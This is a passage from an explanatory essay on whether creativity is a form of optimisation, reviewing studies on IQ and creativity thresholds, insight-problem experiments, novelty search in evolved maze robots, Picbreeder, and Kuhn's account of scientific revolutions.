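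Poor tests can make the correlation between intelligence and creativity look lower than it is. In 1965, Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan reported a correlation of only .09 among 151 children, and many psychologists took this to mean that the two were nearly unrelated. In 2008, Paul Silvia reanalysed their data with a method that uses only what several tests have in common, and the correlation rose to .22. Gerwig and colleagues cite another study that used this kind of method and found a correlation of .63 between general intelligence and creative thinking, which is about as high as the correlation between the two kinds of intelligence test.

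Narrow samples can also lower the correlation. About a third of the samples in Gerwig and colleagues' analysis were university students, who probably differ less in intelligence than the public does. If the correlation in the whole population were .40, and the spread of IQ among the students were 60% of normal, the correlation among the students would be only about .25.

Scores also depend on motivation, knowledge, confidence and typing speed. If a result is the sum of n independent and equally important causes, each correlates with the result at 1/√n, which is .50 for four causes and .25 for sixteen. So intelligence could be as important as any other cause and still correlate weakly with creativity, even if none of the other causes were a creative faculty.

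Researchers can also look at how scores group together. Warne, Golightly and Black (2022), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, gave people two versions of a well-known creativity test and an intelligence test. Before analysing the results, they wrote down nine plausible models of how the scores might be related. None fitted well, so they could not determine whether the tests measure the same thing.

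### Does intelligence stop mattering at 120?

A popular compromise is the threshold hypothesis, which says that intelligence helps creativity up to an IQ of about 120 and makes little or no difference above that. If this were true, something other than intelligence would have to explain why some very intelligent people are much more creative than others.

Researchers often tested the idea by splitting their sample at an IQ of 120 and comparing the correlations on either side. This method can make a threshold appear where there is none. Suppose that every IQ point adds the same amount to the average creativity score, and the correlation in the whole population is .25. The IQs of the 9% of people above 120 vary less, with a standard deviation of about 6 points instead of 15, so their correlation would be about .10, compared with .21 for everyone else. A researcher might conclude that intelligence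 matters about half as much above 120, even though each extra point still adds the same amount. Despite this bias, Kim's analysis found almost no drop in the correlation, which was .235 below 120 and .201 above it.

A better method is to fit two straight lines to the data and let them join at whatever IQ gives the best fit. Emanuel Jauk and colleagues did this in 2013 with 297 people. The lines joined at an IQ of about 85 when people were scored on how many ideas they produced, about 100 when scored on whether they could produce two original ideas, and 120 when scored on whether they could produce many. There was no join for creative achievements, and more intelligence went with more achievement across the whole range. In *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence* (2017), Shi, Wang and colleagues tested 568 Chinese children and found that the lines joined at 109 for fluency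 and flexibility, and 117 for originality.

The largest recent study does not support a threshold at IQ 120 either. In *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested 9,358 students in Hong Kong, aged 6 to 20. They measured intelligence with pattern puzzles and creativity by the number of uses students listed for an object. The correlation between the two was .12. A line with a bend at 120 fit the data no better than a straight line, and the best-fitting bend was at about 102. Below that point, ten more IQ points were associated with one more use, and above it, with about 0.3 more uses.

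Even that bend is somewhat uncertain. The students came from an enrichment programme and had an average IQ of about 120, so if their scores followed a bell curve, only about a tenth of them were below 102. The bend was statistically significant, but the model that included it did only slightly better on the criterion used to choose between models. The students' age also had a correlation of .34 with the number of uses, making it a far better predictor than intelligence.

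*A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* attributes the mixed results to poor statistical methods. Using three methods that treat intelligence as a continuous scale, it found no support for a threshold in either of two samples. Estimates of the threshold range from 85 to 120, depending on the score and the sample, which is hard to reconcile with a real change in how minds work at one level of intelligence.

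The threshold hypothesis may also have started from a mistake in logic. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* explains that it comes from the claim that high intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for high creativity. Suppose intelligence sets a ceiling on creativity, and people's creativity is spread evenly between zero and their ceiling. Average creativity then rises with the ceiling at every level of IQ, rather than levelling off above a threshold. The spread also widens, because the most intelligent people include both the most creative and some of the least. So intelligence could be necessary for creativity without any threshold.

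### Patents, papers and novels

Listing uses for a brick is very different from inventing something, so researchers have also studied what people achieve. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, combined 117 correlations from 30 studies and found an average correlation of .16 between intelligence and creative achievement. The link was stronger for science than for the arts or everyday creativity. Researchers usually measure creative achievement by questionnaire, so modesty affects some of the scores.

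In 2008, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 people who had taken the maths part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by the age of 13. All were in the top 1% of ability for their age. More than 25 years later, those with the highest scores were the most likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. This was also true among people with the same level of degree, so spending longer at university doesn't fully explain the difference.

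This is stronger evidence against the threshold than any test of divergent thinking, because everyone in the sample scored well above the supposed cut-off and the differences between their scores still mattered. But a patent also requires an employer with a laboratory and lawyers, and high scores may have helped people get such jobs. Most patents and papers are also presumably what Boden would call exploration, so the study provides little evidence about who transforms a field.

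In a related study of 2,409 gifted adolescents, the same researchers found that those who were better at maths than at verbal tasks at 13 were more likely to get patents later, while those who were better at verbal tasks were more likely to publish novels. This pattern is easier to explain by ability, knowledge and interest in a particular subject than by a single, general creative faculty.

Personality also matters, especially openness to experience, the trait of being drawn to art, imagination and unfamiliar ideas. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues (2016) studied 1,035 people in four samples and divided this trait into an aesthetic side, which they called openness, and an interest in abstract reasoning, which they called intellect. Openness predicted creative achievement in the arts, and intellect predicted it in the sciences. Jauk and colleagues also found that personality predicted creativity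 better among people above the intelligence thresholds they had identified.

A person could therefore be more creative than an equally intelligent colleague because they enjoy strange ideas and spend more time on them. In Yudkowsky's terms, they have a different search ordering, and perhaps different preferences. Calling either a faculty would be odd, though the difference in what the two people produce could be very large.

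### Sudden solutions

Correlations only show who does well, so insight problems are useful for studying how they do it. In one example, a prisoner in a tower has a rope half as long as he needs. He divides it in half, ties the two parts together and escapes. Most people imagine him cutting across the rope, which would leave him no better off, and may be stuck until they realise that he could have split it lengthwise.

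The Gestalt psychologists, a German school of the early twentieth century, thought that such solutions come from restructuring the whole problem rather than working through it step by step. Ohlsson's *The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry* (1990) defines restructuring as a change in how the solver represents the current state of the search. By that definition, restructuring could be part of a search.

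According to Simon's theory, people solve many ordinary problems by comparing where they are with where they want to be and choosing a step that reduces the difference. If so, they should feel themselves getting closer. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested this prediction by having people mark a line from "cold" to "hot" every 15 seconds while they worked.

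Their first experiment, with usable ratings from 19 people, compared five insight problems with five multi-step puzzles, such as measuring out 77 ounces of water with jugs of other sizes. The second, with usable ratings from 39 students, compared insight problems with school algebra. In both, warmth ratings tended to climb steadily on the multi-step puzzles and algebra, but stayed low on the insight problems until people reached an answer. In an earlier study by Metcalfe, warmth ratings on insight problems were more likely to climb steadily when people were about to give a wrong answer.

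The students in the second experiment also predicted which problems they would solve. Their rankings of the algebra problems were fairly accurate, but their rankings of the insight problems were little better than chance. They expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved only 34%. Other students' success rate on a problem was a much better guide than a student's own feeling about it.

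Warmth tended to rise more steeply for ordinary problems than for insight problems, but there were many exceptions. Metcalfe and Wiebe compared the steepness of the rise in pairs of problems, using a measure that averaged .26 in the first experiment and .35 in the second. Leaving aside ties, these figures mean that warmth rose more steeply for the ordinary problem in about 63% and 68% of the pairs, and for the insight problem in roughly a third. When people say for themselves which solutions came by insight, warmth does not always distinguish those solutions from the others.

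Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no clear criterion for what counted as an insight problem, and proposed defining one by the sudden jump in warmth. That would make problems easier to classify, but insight would then be sudden by definition.

A search can produce a sudden solution. Someone trying fifty keys in a lock is searching, but a wrong key gives no sign of how close they are to the right one, so their warmth ratings would stay flat and then jump. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people solving insight problems lack a reliable sense of progress, and that comparing each step with the goal doesn't explain their success, but they don't show that people have stopped searching.

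### Which assumption goes first

Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, proposed a more detailed account of restructuring. People first represent a problem using past experience, and that representation determines which solutions they consider. If none of those works, they get stuck. They can make progress again by dropping an assumption about what is allowed, or by breaking up something they had seen as a single unit.

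Knoblich and colleagues tested the theory with false equations in Roman numerals, made of matchsticks. People had to make each equation true by moving one stick. The researchers predicted that an assumption would be harder to drop the more of the equation it governed. Changing a number should be easiest, changing a plus or minus sign harder, and accepting an equation in which a number merely equals itself hardest. They also expected people to have trouble breaking up an X, because its two slanted sticks mean nothing separately, unlike the parts of VII.

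Twenty students in Hamburg had up to five minutes for each problem. They then solved a second set that needed the same kinds of move:

| Equation | Solution | What the solver has to do | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Change the numbers | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | Change a plus to a minus | 155 seconds | 38 seconds |
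| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | Break up the X to make a V | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | Turn the plus into an equals sign | 300 seconds (the limit) | 10 seconds |

The times came out in the predicted order, and a second experiment with 38 people and new equations gave much the same result. More than half of the students failed to solve the last problem within the time limit, yet they solved the next one like it in a median of 10 seconds. The experimenters had shown the solution to anyone who ran out of time, and that single example was enough to remove the difficulty.

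The last problem is very hard even though it has few possible moves. The equation has only 13 sticks, so even if each could go to 20 places, there would be just 260 moves, which a simple program could check almost instantly. People seem to leave out the right move, or try it late, because it conflicts with what they learned about equations at school.

This fits the idea that changing the rules is itself a search, as in Wiggins's formal model. People dropped assumptions in a non-random order and seem to have started with those whose removal would change the least, so they searched through rule changes in order, as they did with moves. Knoblich and colleagues describe this as one of the mind's responses to persistent failure and do not think it is deliberate.

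The experiment is also of limited use for assessing Deutsch's argument, because the participants changed their ideas about what an equation could look like but not their goal, which was to make a true equation with one move. Laboratory puzzles nearly always have a fixed solution that the experimenter already knows. They can test whether people revise their concepts during a search, but they provide almost no evidence about how people come to revise their goals.

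On other puzzles, people seem to mix search and restructuring. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* describes how 168 people tried to turn five matchstick squares into four, and explains their performance as an interplay of the two. Solvers often get stuck, search again and get stuck again before they find the answer. *Testing Two Cognitive Theories of Insight* compares the theory that people change how they represent the problem with the theory that they monitor their progress and try something new when it is too slow. Solvers' eye movements and performance gave some support to both, but changes in representation predicted performance better.

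### Dominoes and candles

People who think insight is a special process often point out that theories of search have explained many kinds of problem but not insight problems. *What makes an insight problem?* describes a 1990 study by Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon as an exception. In their puzzle, people have to work out whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two diagonally opposite corners are removed.

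Most people start by trying to arrange the dominoes. A graduate student in chemical engineering spent 18 hours on the problem and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. No arrangement can work, because the missing corners were the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each.

Kaplan and Simon gave people four versions of the board. One was blank, one had the usual two colours, one had squares labelled "black" and "pink", and one had squares labelled "bread" and "butter". People solved the bread-and-butter version fastest and the blank one slowest, presumably because bread and butter make people think of pairs. Kaplan and Simon argued that solvers stop searching for an arrangement and start searching for a new way to represent the problem. A useful heuristic for this second search is to notice what stays the same across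 failures. For example, every failed attempt might leave two squares of the same colour uncovered.

This partly fills the gap in Simon's earlier account, because it gives searchers a way to recognise a promising representation before they have solved the problem with it. It works less well as a general theory of where representations come from, because the colours were already on most of the boards and the solver only had to notice that they mattered.

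Kaplan (1988), in *AHA!*, also built a computer model of a different puzzle, in which people have to attach a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle in it. People find this harder when the tacks are in the box, because they see the box only as a container. The model has no special mechanism for insight and is a network of linked units for the objects and their possible uses. The most active combination becomes the next idea, and a bad idea gets negative feedback.

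Kaplan compared the model with an experiment in which people saw the objects in a picture. When every object had a label, all participants solved the problem, and the model needed 4 ideas. Without labels, 85% of participants solved it, and the model needed 10. When the only label was "tacks", pointing at the box of tacks, 77% solved it, and the model got stuck after 11 ideas. So ordinary processes can reproduce some of the pattern seen in people solving insight problems. But Kaplan built the model's network from a description of the problem and from trials with human solvers. The network already contained the box as a separate object, so the model only had to bring up that view, not invent it.

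The feeling of insight also depends on what the solver already knows. Chess players solve the domino puzzle faster than other people, but *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that they have a weaker "Aha!" experience. According to *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable*, they find the solution less surprising and are more certain of it, but do no better than others on a coin puzzle, where knowing chess doesn't help. The same solution can therefore feel like an insight to one person and fairly obvious to another, as we should expect if insight is the feeling of finding an answer low in one's own search ordering.

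### Working memory and insight

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and work on it, is closely related to reasoning ability. If insight were a separate process that did not rely on deliberate thought, people with better working memory might have no advantage at it, or might even do worse. In *Working Memory Capacity, Attentional Focus, and Problem Solving*, Wiley and Jarosz (2012) argue that good working memory helps with analytic problems by keeping attention on a narrow part of the search, and they review evidence that too much focus can harm creative problem solving.

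*Much Ado About Aha!* (Chuderski and Jastrzębski, 2018) reports a larger study, in which 318 adults completed 13 working-memory tasks, 4 reasoning tests and 40 insight problems, including matchstick problems. Working memory predicted 51.8% of the variation in how well people solved the insight problems (a correlation of about .72). Reasoning ability and insight shared 84.6% of their variation. The link with working memory was equally strong whether or not people said they had experienced an insight, and it did not weaken among the most able.

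These correlations are far higher than the .25 for divergent thinking, probably in part because insight problems have right answers, as intelligence tests do, while listing uses for a brick does not. Chuderski and Jastrzębski also combined many tasks, which removes much of the noise in any single one. Psychologists can find a weak link between creativity and intelligence or a very strong one, depending on which tasks they call creative.

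Chuderski and Jastrzębski conclude that working memory leaves little about insight unexplained. Their study makes it hard to believe in a faculty of insight that some people have and other equally good reasoners lack, but it is less conclusive about the process. Restructuring and step-by-step search could be different processes that both work better in people with a good working memory, just as arms and legs do different jobs even though people with long arms usually have long legs.

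In *The Relationship Between Working Memory and Insight Depends on Moderators*, DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth (2017) replied to an earlier paper by the same two researchers, arguing that insight uses both demanding processes and looser, associative ones, so the effect of working memory depends on the person, the situation and the problem. *Insightful Imagery is Related to Working Memory Updating* cites a study that tried to separate these contributions. Working memory predicted success on problems that needed both search and restructuring, but not on problems designed to isolate restructuring. This is the most direct evidence here that restructuring draws on something different from ordinary search. However, a study can fail to find a correlation just because its problems measure ability poorly, as the early studies of divergent thinking showed.

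## Experiments with search that has no fixed objective

People often get stuck on insight problems because the moves that seem to bring them closer to a solution are the wrong ones. Computer searches get stuck in much the same way, but researchers can rerun a search hundreds of times and change only its objective, which they can't do with a person.

Most of these experiments use evolutionary algorithms. The program starts with a population of random candidates, such as controllers for a robot, and gives each one a score, called its fitness. The best candidates become parents. The program makes offspring by copying a parent with small random changes or by mixing two parents, then scores the offspring too. After hundreds of generations the best candidate may be very good, although nothing in the program represents why it works.

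### When getting closer doesn't help

An objective can reward every step of apparent progress and still prevent success. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such an objective deceptive and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers outward. To escape, the person must first push them inward, which looks like getting more stuck.

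The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied deception by evolving controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. Each controller was a small neural network that turned the robot's sensor readings into steering. A controller's fitness was higher the closer the robot was to the exit, measured in a straight line, when time ran out.

Suppose one robot stops in a dead end, 20 units from the exit but behind a wall. Another gets halfway along the real route and stops 90 units from the exit. The first robot scores better because it is closer, so its offspring take over the population. They could reach the exit only by moving away from it for a while, and any that try this get worse scores and leave few offspring.

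Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley had introduced in 2008, gives no reward for approaching the exit. The program first describes each robot's behaviour in a few numbers. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. It then compares that place with where the rest of the population stopped, and with an archive of unusual stopping places from earlier generations. The robot's score is its average distance from the k nearest of these:

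novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's behaviour, and the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ. In the maze experiments k was 15, and "dist" was the square of the ordinary distance. The robots with the highest scores become parents, and the program adds to the archive any behaviour that scores above a threshold.

With k = 3 for simplicity, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 units from its three nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 5, while one that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122. Stopping in a dead end therefore scores highly only until several robots have stopped there. Reaching the exit earns no bonus, and the program checks for it only to determine when to stop.

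Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with rewarding robots for getting close to the exit, running each method 40 times on each of two mazes. On the easier maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robot trials on average and rewarding closeness needed about 56,000. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs and rewarding closeness in 3. Giving the robots random scores succeeded in 4, so rewarding closeness did no better than chance on that maze.

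They also evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Nearly all the early robots fell over, so rewarding distance favoured the ones that fell furthest. Across 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres when distance was the objective.

### Rewarding surprise

A behaviour can be new but predictable. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, therefore rewarded robots for departing from a forecast. Their program grouped the places where each generation's robots stopped into clusters. To predict each cluster's next centre, it extended a line from the centre two generations ago through the centre in the last generation. Robots that stopped far from the nearest predictions scored highest. A robot could score highly by returning to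 an old place if the population had seemed to be leaving it.

On the hardest of four mazes, the search for closeness succeeded in 0 of 100 runs, novelty search in 48 and surprise search in 67. A version of surprise search without the forecasts succeeded in 39, so the forecasts probably helped. Surprise here differs from Yudkowsky's or Simonton's because it involves no judgement of value. A robot that departs from the program's forecast by driving into a new corner scores as well as one that finds a better route.

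These mazes exaggerate the advantage, because people designed them to be deceptive. Gravina and colleagues also tuned the settings for each maze, and tried about four times as many settings for surprise search as for novelty search. They then fixed the settings and ran each method 50 times on each of 60 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search succeeded more often than the search for closeness to the exit in 40% of these mazes, and less often in 15%. Surprise search succeeded more often than novelty search in 40%, and less often in 8%. Surprise search averaged about 72,000 robot trials, novelty search 76,000 and the search for closeness 84,000. In mazes that aren't designed to be deceptive, closeness to the exit is of some use as a guide, though slightly worse than novelty.

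### Stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley argue much more broadly that the intermediate discoveries on the way to a goal, which they call stepping stones, often look nothing like the goal. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) gives the example of YouTube, which started as a video dating site. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley also argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its scores help a searcher decide which way to go.

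Their best-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating the shade or colour of every point from its position. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor picked the ones they liked, and the program randomly altered the networks behind them to make 15 more. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed further. One line of pictures passed through shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish before reaching a convincing skull after 74 generations.

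Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then made that skull the objective. They used the same kind of network and the same evolutionary algorithm, but a program chose the parents by how closely they matched the skull. None of the 20 runs came close, although each produced 4.5 million pictures (30,000 generations of 150). The visitors would have seen about 1,100 on the way to the original skull.

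One visitor had evolved a simpler picture, of an eye, in 12 generations. Only one of 20 automatic runs reproduced it, after 4,840 generations. The early ancestors of the original eye looked nothing like an eye, so a better measure of resemblance would have scored them even lower.

However, this comparison is unfair to search with an objective. Woolley and Stanley chose the skull as a target because it had already turned up, without anyone asking the visitors for one. Thirty coin flips always produce some sequence, and repeating that sequence takes about a billion attempts on average. This doesn't show that flipping coins without a goal is a good way to search. "Any picture that somebody likes" is a far larger target than one particular skull, so by Yudkowsky's measure it should be easier to hit.

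Woolley and Stanley partly anticipate this. They answer that the real achievement was the steady supply of recognisable pictures, including cars, dolphins, butterflies and apples. This is a good answer, because nearly all the pictures such networks can draw are meaningless blobs. It shows that Picbreeder was an effective way to find interesting pictures, but not how well a search with a suitably broad objective would have done.

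Another of their results suggests that stepping stones are only part of the explanation. The simplest target was a random picture from a network with five connections, like Picbreeder's first-generation networks. A search for it should need hardly any stepping stones, yet 6 of the 20 runs failed. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure, so that the search only had to find the strengths of the five connections, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. So part of the difficulty was searching for the structure and the connection strengths at the same time.

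Picbreeder also had criteria, since visitors chose the pictures they preferred, but those criteria could change whenever something unexpected appeared. Visitors who set out to breed a flower or a butterfly were often frustrated, while novices with no particular aim frequently found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations. This is much like Deutsch's example of the artist with a half-finished work. Of these experiments, Picbreeder best supports his claim that people make their objectives during the search.

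### A bad objective or a bad score?

The maze results do not support that claim in the same way, because novelty search has a fixed objective. Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty", and the formula for measuring novelty stays the same throughout a run, even though the places that count as novel keep changing. Schmidhuber's curious machine works similarly, with a fixed reward for compression.

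People also built knowledge into the formula. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped because they wanted a robot that could reach a destination. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, two robots on opposite sides of the maze could count as identical, and novelty search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

Novelty is also a poor guide when there are endless easy ways to be different. After Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, robots could score well on novelty by wandering in slightly different directions. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 2, which is not a meaningful difference. With the outer walls in place, a more detailed description of behaviour did not by itself noticeably slow novelty search, even when it recorded 200 positions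 along each robot's path and so used 400 numbers instead of 2.

Many researchers now combine novelty with quality. In quality-diversity methods, a program looks for many different behaviours, but candidates that behave similarly compete on performance. When Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment, novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with closeness to the exit found more exact ones. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, let a person pick out promising robots and start short searches from them, either for novelty or for the exit. This solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone.

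Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, argue that people who blame objectives are confusing two things. The objective is what someone wants, such as a robot that reaches the exit. The objective function is the score that guides the search, and it need not be a measure of closeness. They evolved a population of scoring functions alongside the robots, each with its own weights a and b:

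score = a × (1 / distance from exit) + b × novelty

Each robot kept the highest score that any of the functions gave it. In the mazes tested, this method did about as well as novelty search or slightly better, while the search for closeness failed. The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because novelty was one of the method's two ingredients and may account for most of its success.

If the score were the distance a robot still had to travel along the corridors, a dead end would score badly and every move along the right route would improve the score. The goal would be the same, but the search would no longer be deceptive. However, calculating this score requires already knowing the way through the maze. For a problem like reconciling quantum theory with general relativity, nobody knows which steps lead to a solution.

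These experiments therefore show that a naive objective function can guide a search badly, but they do not refute the claim that creativity is optimisation. They fit Yudkowsky's version of that claim fairly well, because he separates what an agent prefers from the order in which it searches. The researchers preferred robots that reached the exit, and the program tried robots in a better order when it favoured novelty than when it favoured closeness to the exit.

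But the experiments are strong evidence against the idea that anyone who can state a goal precisely only has to search harder to reach it. In one of the mazes that Gravina and colleagues used, the search that rewarded closeness to the goal made good progress at first and then stopped improving. Further trials mostly sent more robots into the same dead end. A searcher also needs a way to recognise good intermediate steps.

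### Designs without a designer

Woolley and Stanley point out that natural selection produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain without aiming at any of them. Whether it did so by optimising is unclear. Lehman and Stanley cite several biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, who doubt that selection drives life towards greater complexity. Gould argues that life began near the lower limit of complexity, so random change had more room to increase complexity than to reduce it. Strong selection may even hinder major improvements by eliminating the clumsy intermediate forms they need.

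Lehman and Stanley call this view controversial. They suggest seeing evolution partly as a passive novelty search with a minimum standard. An organism has to be good enough to reproduce, and one that finds a new way of living escapes some of its competitors. This process is looser than steering towards a best design, but the minimum standard is still demanding because hardly any arrangement of matter can reproduce. Yudkowsky can therefore still fairly call it optimisation.

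Engineers have also obtained original designs from evolutionary algorithms. In 2006 NASA launched small satellites with antennas that one such algorithm had designed, shaped rather like bent paper clips. Boden's example, which Budd and Scarfe repeat, is a circuit that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved in 2002. Their search had a fixed objective, a regular oscillation, but the resulting circuit worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers, an ability nobody had designed or asked for.

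Genetic programming applies the same method to computer programs, often by swapping branches between tree-shaped sets of instructions. Lehman and Stanley think researchers could achieve far more with it if they relied less on explicit objectives. In one standard test, where a program steers an artificial ant, they found that novelty search did better than rewarding success. Surprising results are common enough in this field that Lehman and other researchers (2020) published a collection of first-hand accounts. They noted that people often treat such surprises as obstacles and leave them out of their papers.

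Many of these designs are creative by the standard definition, because they are new and they work. The algorithms that produced them have nothing like general intelligence. An algorithm that designs antennas cannot plan a holiday, and natural selection does not meet Yudkowsky's requirement that intelligence be efficient. So a system can produce creative things without general intelligence, whether or not the reverse is possible. This supports the claim that creativity is a form of optimisation and undermines any claim that creativity and general intelligence always occur together.

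Deutsch can accept all this, because he already distinguishes evolution from explanation. The evolved circuit picked up radio waves, but neither the circuit nor the algorithm contained any theory of radio. His claim that creativity and general intelligence are inseparable then applies only to the creation of explanations. People who think that creativity requires an agent can call the designs original but not creative. For the antenna, engineers chose the problem and how to score the answers, so the algorithm did only part of what an inventor does.

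### How the skull was made

Some of the same researchers now argue that the way a search reaches its result affects what the system can create afterwards. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared the Picbreeder skull with a copy that looked identical. To make the copy, they took a network with the same layout as the original, gave it random connection strengths, and used gradient descent to train it to draw the skull. This method, which underlies most modern AI, repeatedly adjusts all the connections to reduce the error.

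The networks behind the two images were very different. Each unit responds to every point in the picture, so Kumar and colleagues could draw its response as an image. In the Picbreeder network, the symmetry of the face appeared in the early layers, and many of the same units drew both sides. In the copy, the layers before the output showed an irregular patchwork, and the two sides became symmetrical only in the final output. When the researchers changed one connection at a time, the Picbreeder skull opened its mouth or winked, while the copy just became distorted.

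They call the copy's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate parts of the network handle what should be one concept, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, even in large AI models. This would matter for creativity because a person inventing a variation has to know which regularities to keep. For example, someone drawing a butterfly with one small wing would probably shrink that wing's pattern to fit.

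Budd and Scarfe build a general account of creativity on this. They think creators must understand how the ideas they borrow developed, and compare people without that understanding to a forger who can copy the Mona Lisa perfectly but can't paint a new portrait. They also use this understanding to distinguish creativity from luck. The engineer Percy Spencer invented the microwave oven after a chocolate bar melted in his pocket near a radar set. He would have understood what the melted chocolate meant whichever day he found it, whereas a monkey that typed *Hamlet* by chance could not go on to write *Macbeth*.

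Yudkowsky's measure gives both skulls the same score if it is applied only to the pictures, but it would score the Picbreeder network higher if it were applied to what each network could draw next with a small change. Like the example of the lucky chess machine, this result is a reason to judge creative systems on more than one product, but it doesn't show that creativity is something other than optimisation.

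It is also uncertain whether the fixed objective caused the mess. The Picbreeder network grew piece by piece from a small one, while the copy had a fixed layout from the start. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret images chose the pictures. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but it had no neat controls for the mouth or eyes. This experiment also did not separate the effect of the open-ended choices from that of growing the network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), gradient descent found well-organised solutions, but only in networks within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections.

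The evidence from large models is thinner. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They accept that such errors can disappear as models grow, but argue that the fractures may remain underneath. This may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test by asking a model questions. AI systems trained by gradient descent have proved famous conjectures, so any fractures they have do not prevent all original work.

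*Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (Freeborn, 2026) offers an explanation that puts less blame on the objective. Many solutions fit the same data, and training usually finds a patchwork first. Once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to unify it. If so, adding some pressure to unify should help.

In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, trained a network to draw a Picbreeder butterfly while keeping its internal activity simple enough for a second network to compress. In successful runs, the internal patterns became more regular and symmetrical, but the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate. Results varied with the random starting point.

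An arithmetic task gave clearer figures. A network learned division in a number system that wraps round at 97, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock. It was trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems and soon answered those correctly, but it typically took 98,000 training steps to solve the other half. With the best version of the second network, it took 8,000 steps.

Sheppard and colleagues conclude that open-ended search may not be necessary for good representations. If so, Budd and Scarfe overstate the importance of the path a search takes, because a different path can lead to a similar internal organisation. A fixed objective can also produce that organisation if it rewards compression as well as accuracy, much as Schmidhuber proposed. But Sheppard and colleagues got the idea of rewarding regularity from the Picbreeder networks, which nobody had bred to be regular.

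## Scientific revolutions as case studies

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists in the middle of a revolution often cannot agree on whether a search has succeeded, because the two sides judge theories by different standards. By contrast, everyone can agree on this when someone solves a matchstick puzzle or a robot gets out of a maze. If he was right, science has made some of its largest advances without an objective that stayed the same throughout.

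### What changes in a revolution

Kuhn called most research normal science. Scientists in the same field share a theory, a stock of model solutions that students learn to imitate, and a sense of which problems matter and what would count as solving them. Within these limits they solve puzzles, much as Newell and Simon's programs searched a given problem space. If a puzzle goes unsolved, people usually blame the solver before the theory. In the 1740s, calculations from Newton's laws gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit slowly turns. The mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed changing the law of gravity, then found that his calculation had been incomplete and that Newton's law gave the right answer.

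When enough important puzzles go unsolved for decades, scientists begin to doubt the theory itself and argue about fundamentals, which Kuhn called a crisis. A revolution ends the crisis by replacing the theory, along with some of the standards for judging explanations. Many seventeenth-century scientists thought that a proper explanation of motion had to involve one thing pushing another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space and he couldn't say how, so by their standard it hardly explained anything. A few generations later, most physicists accepted attraction at a distance as a basic fact and had stopped asking for the mechanism.

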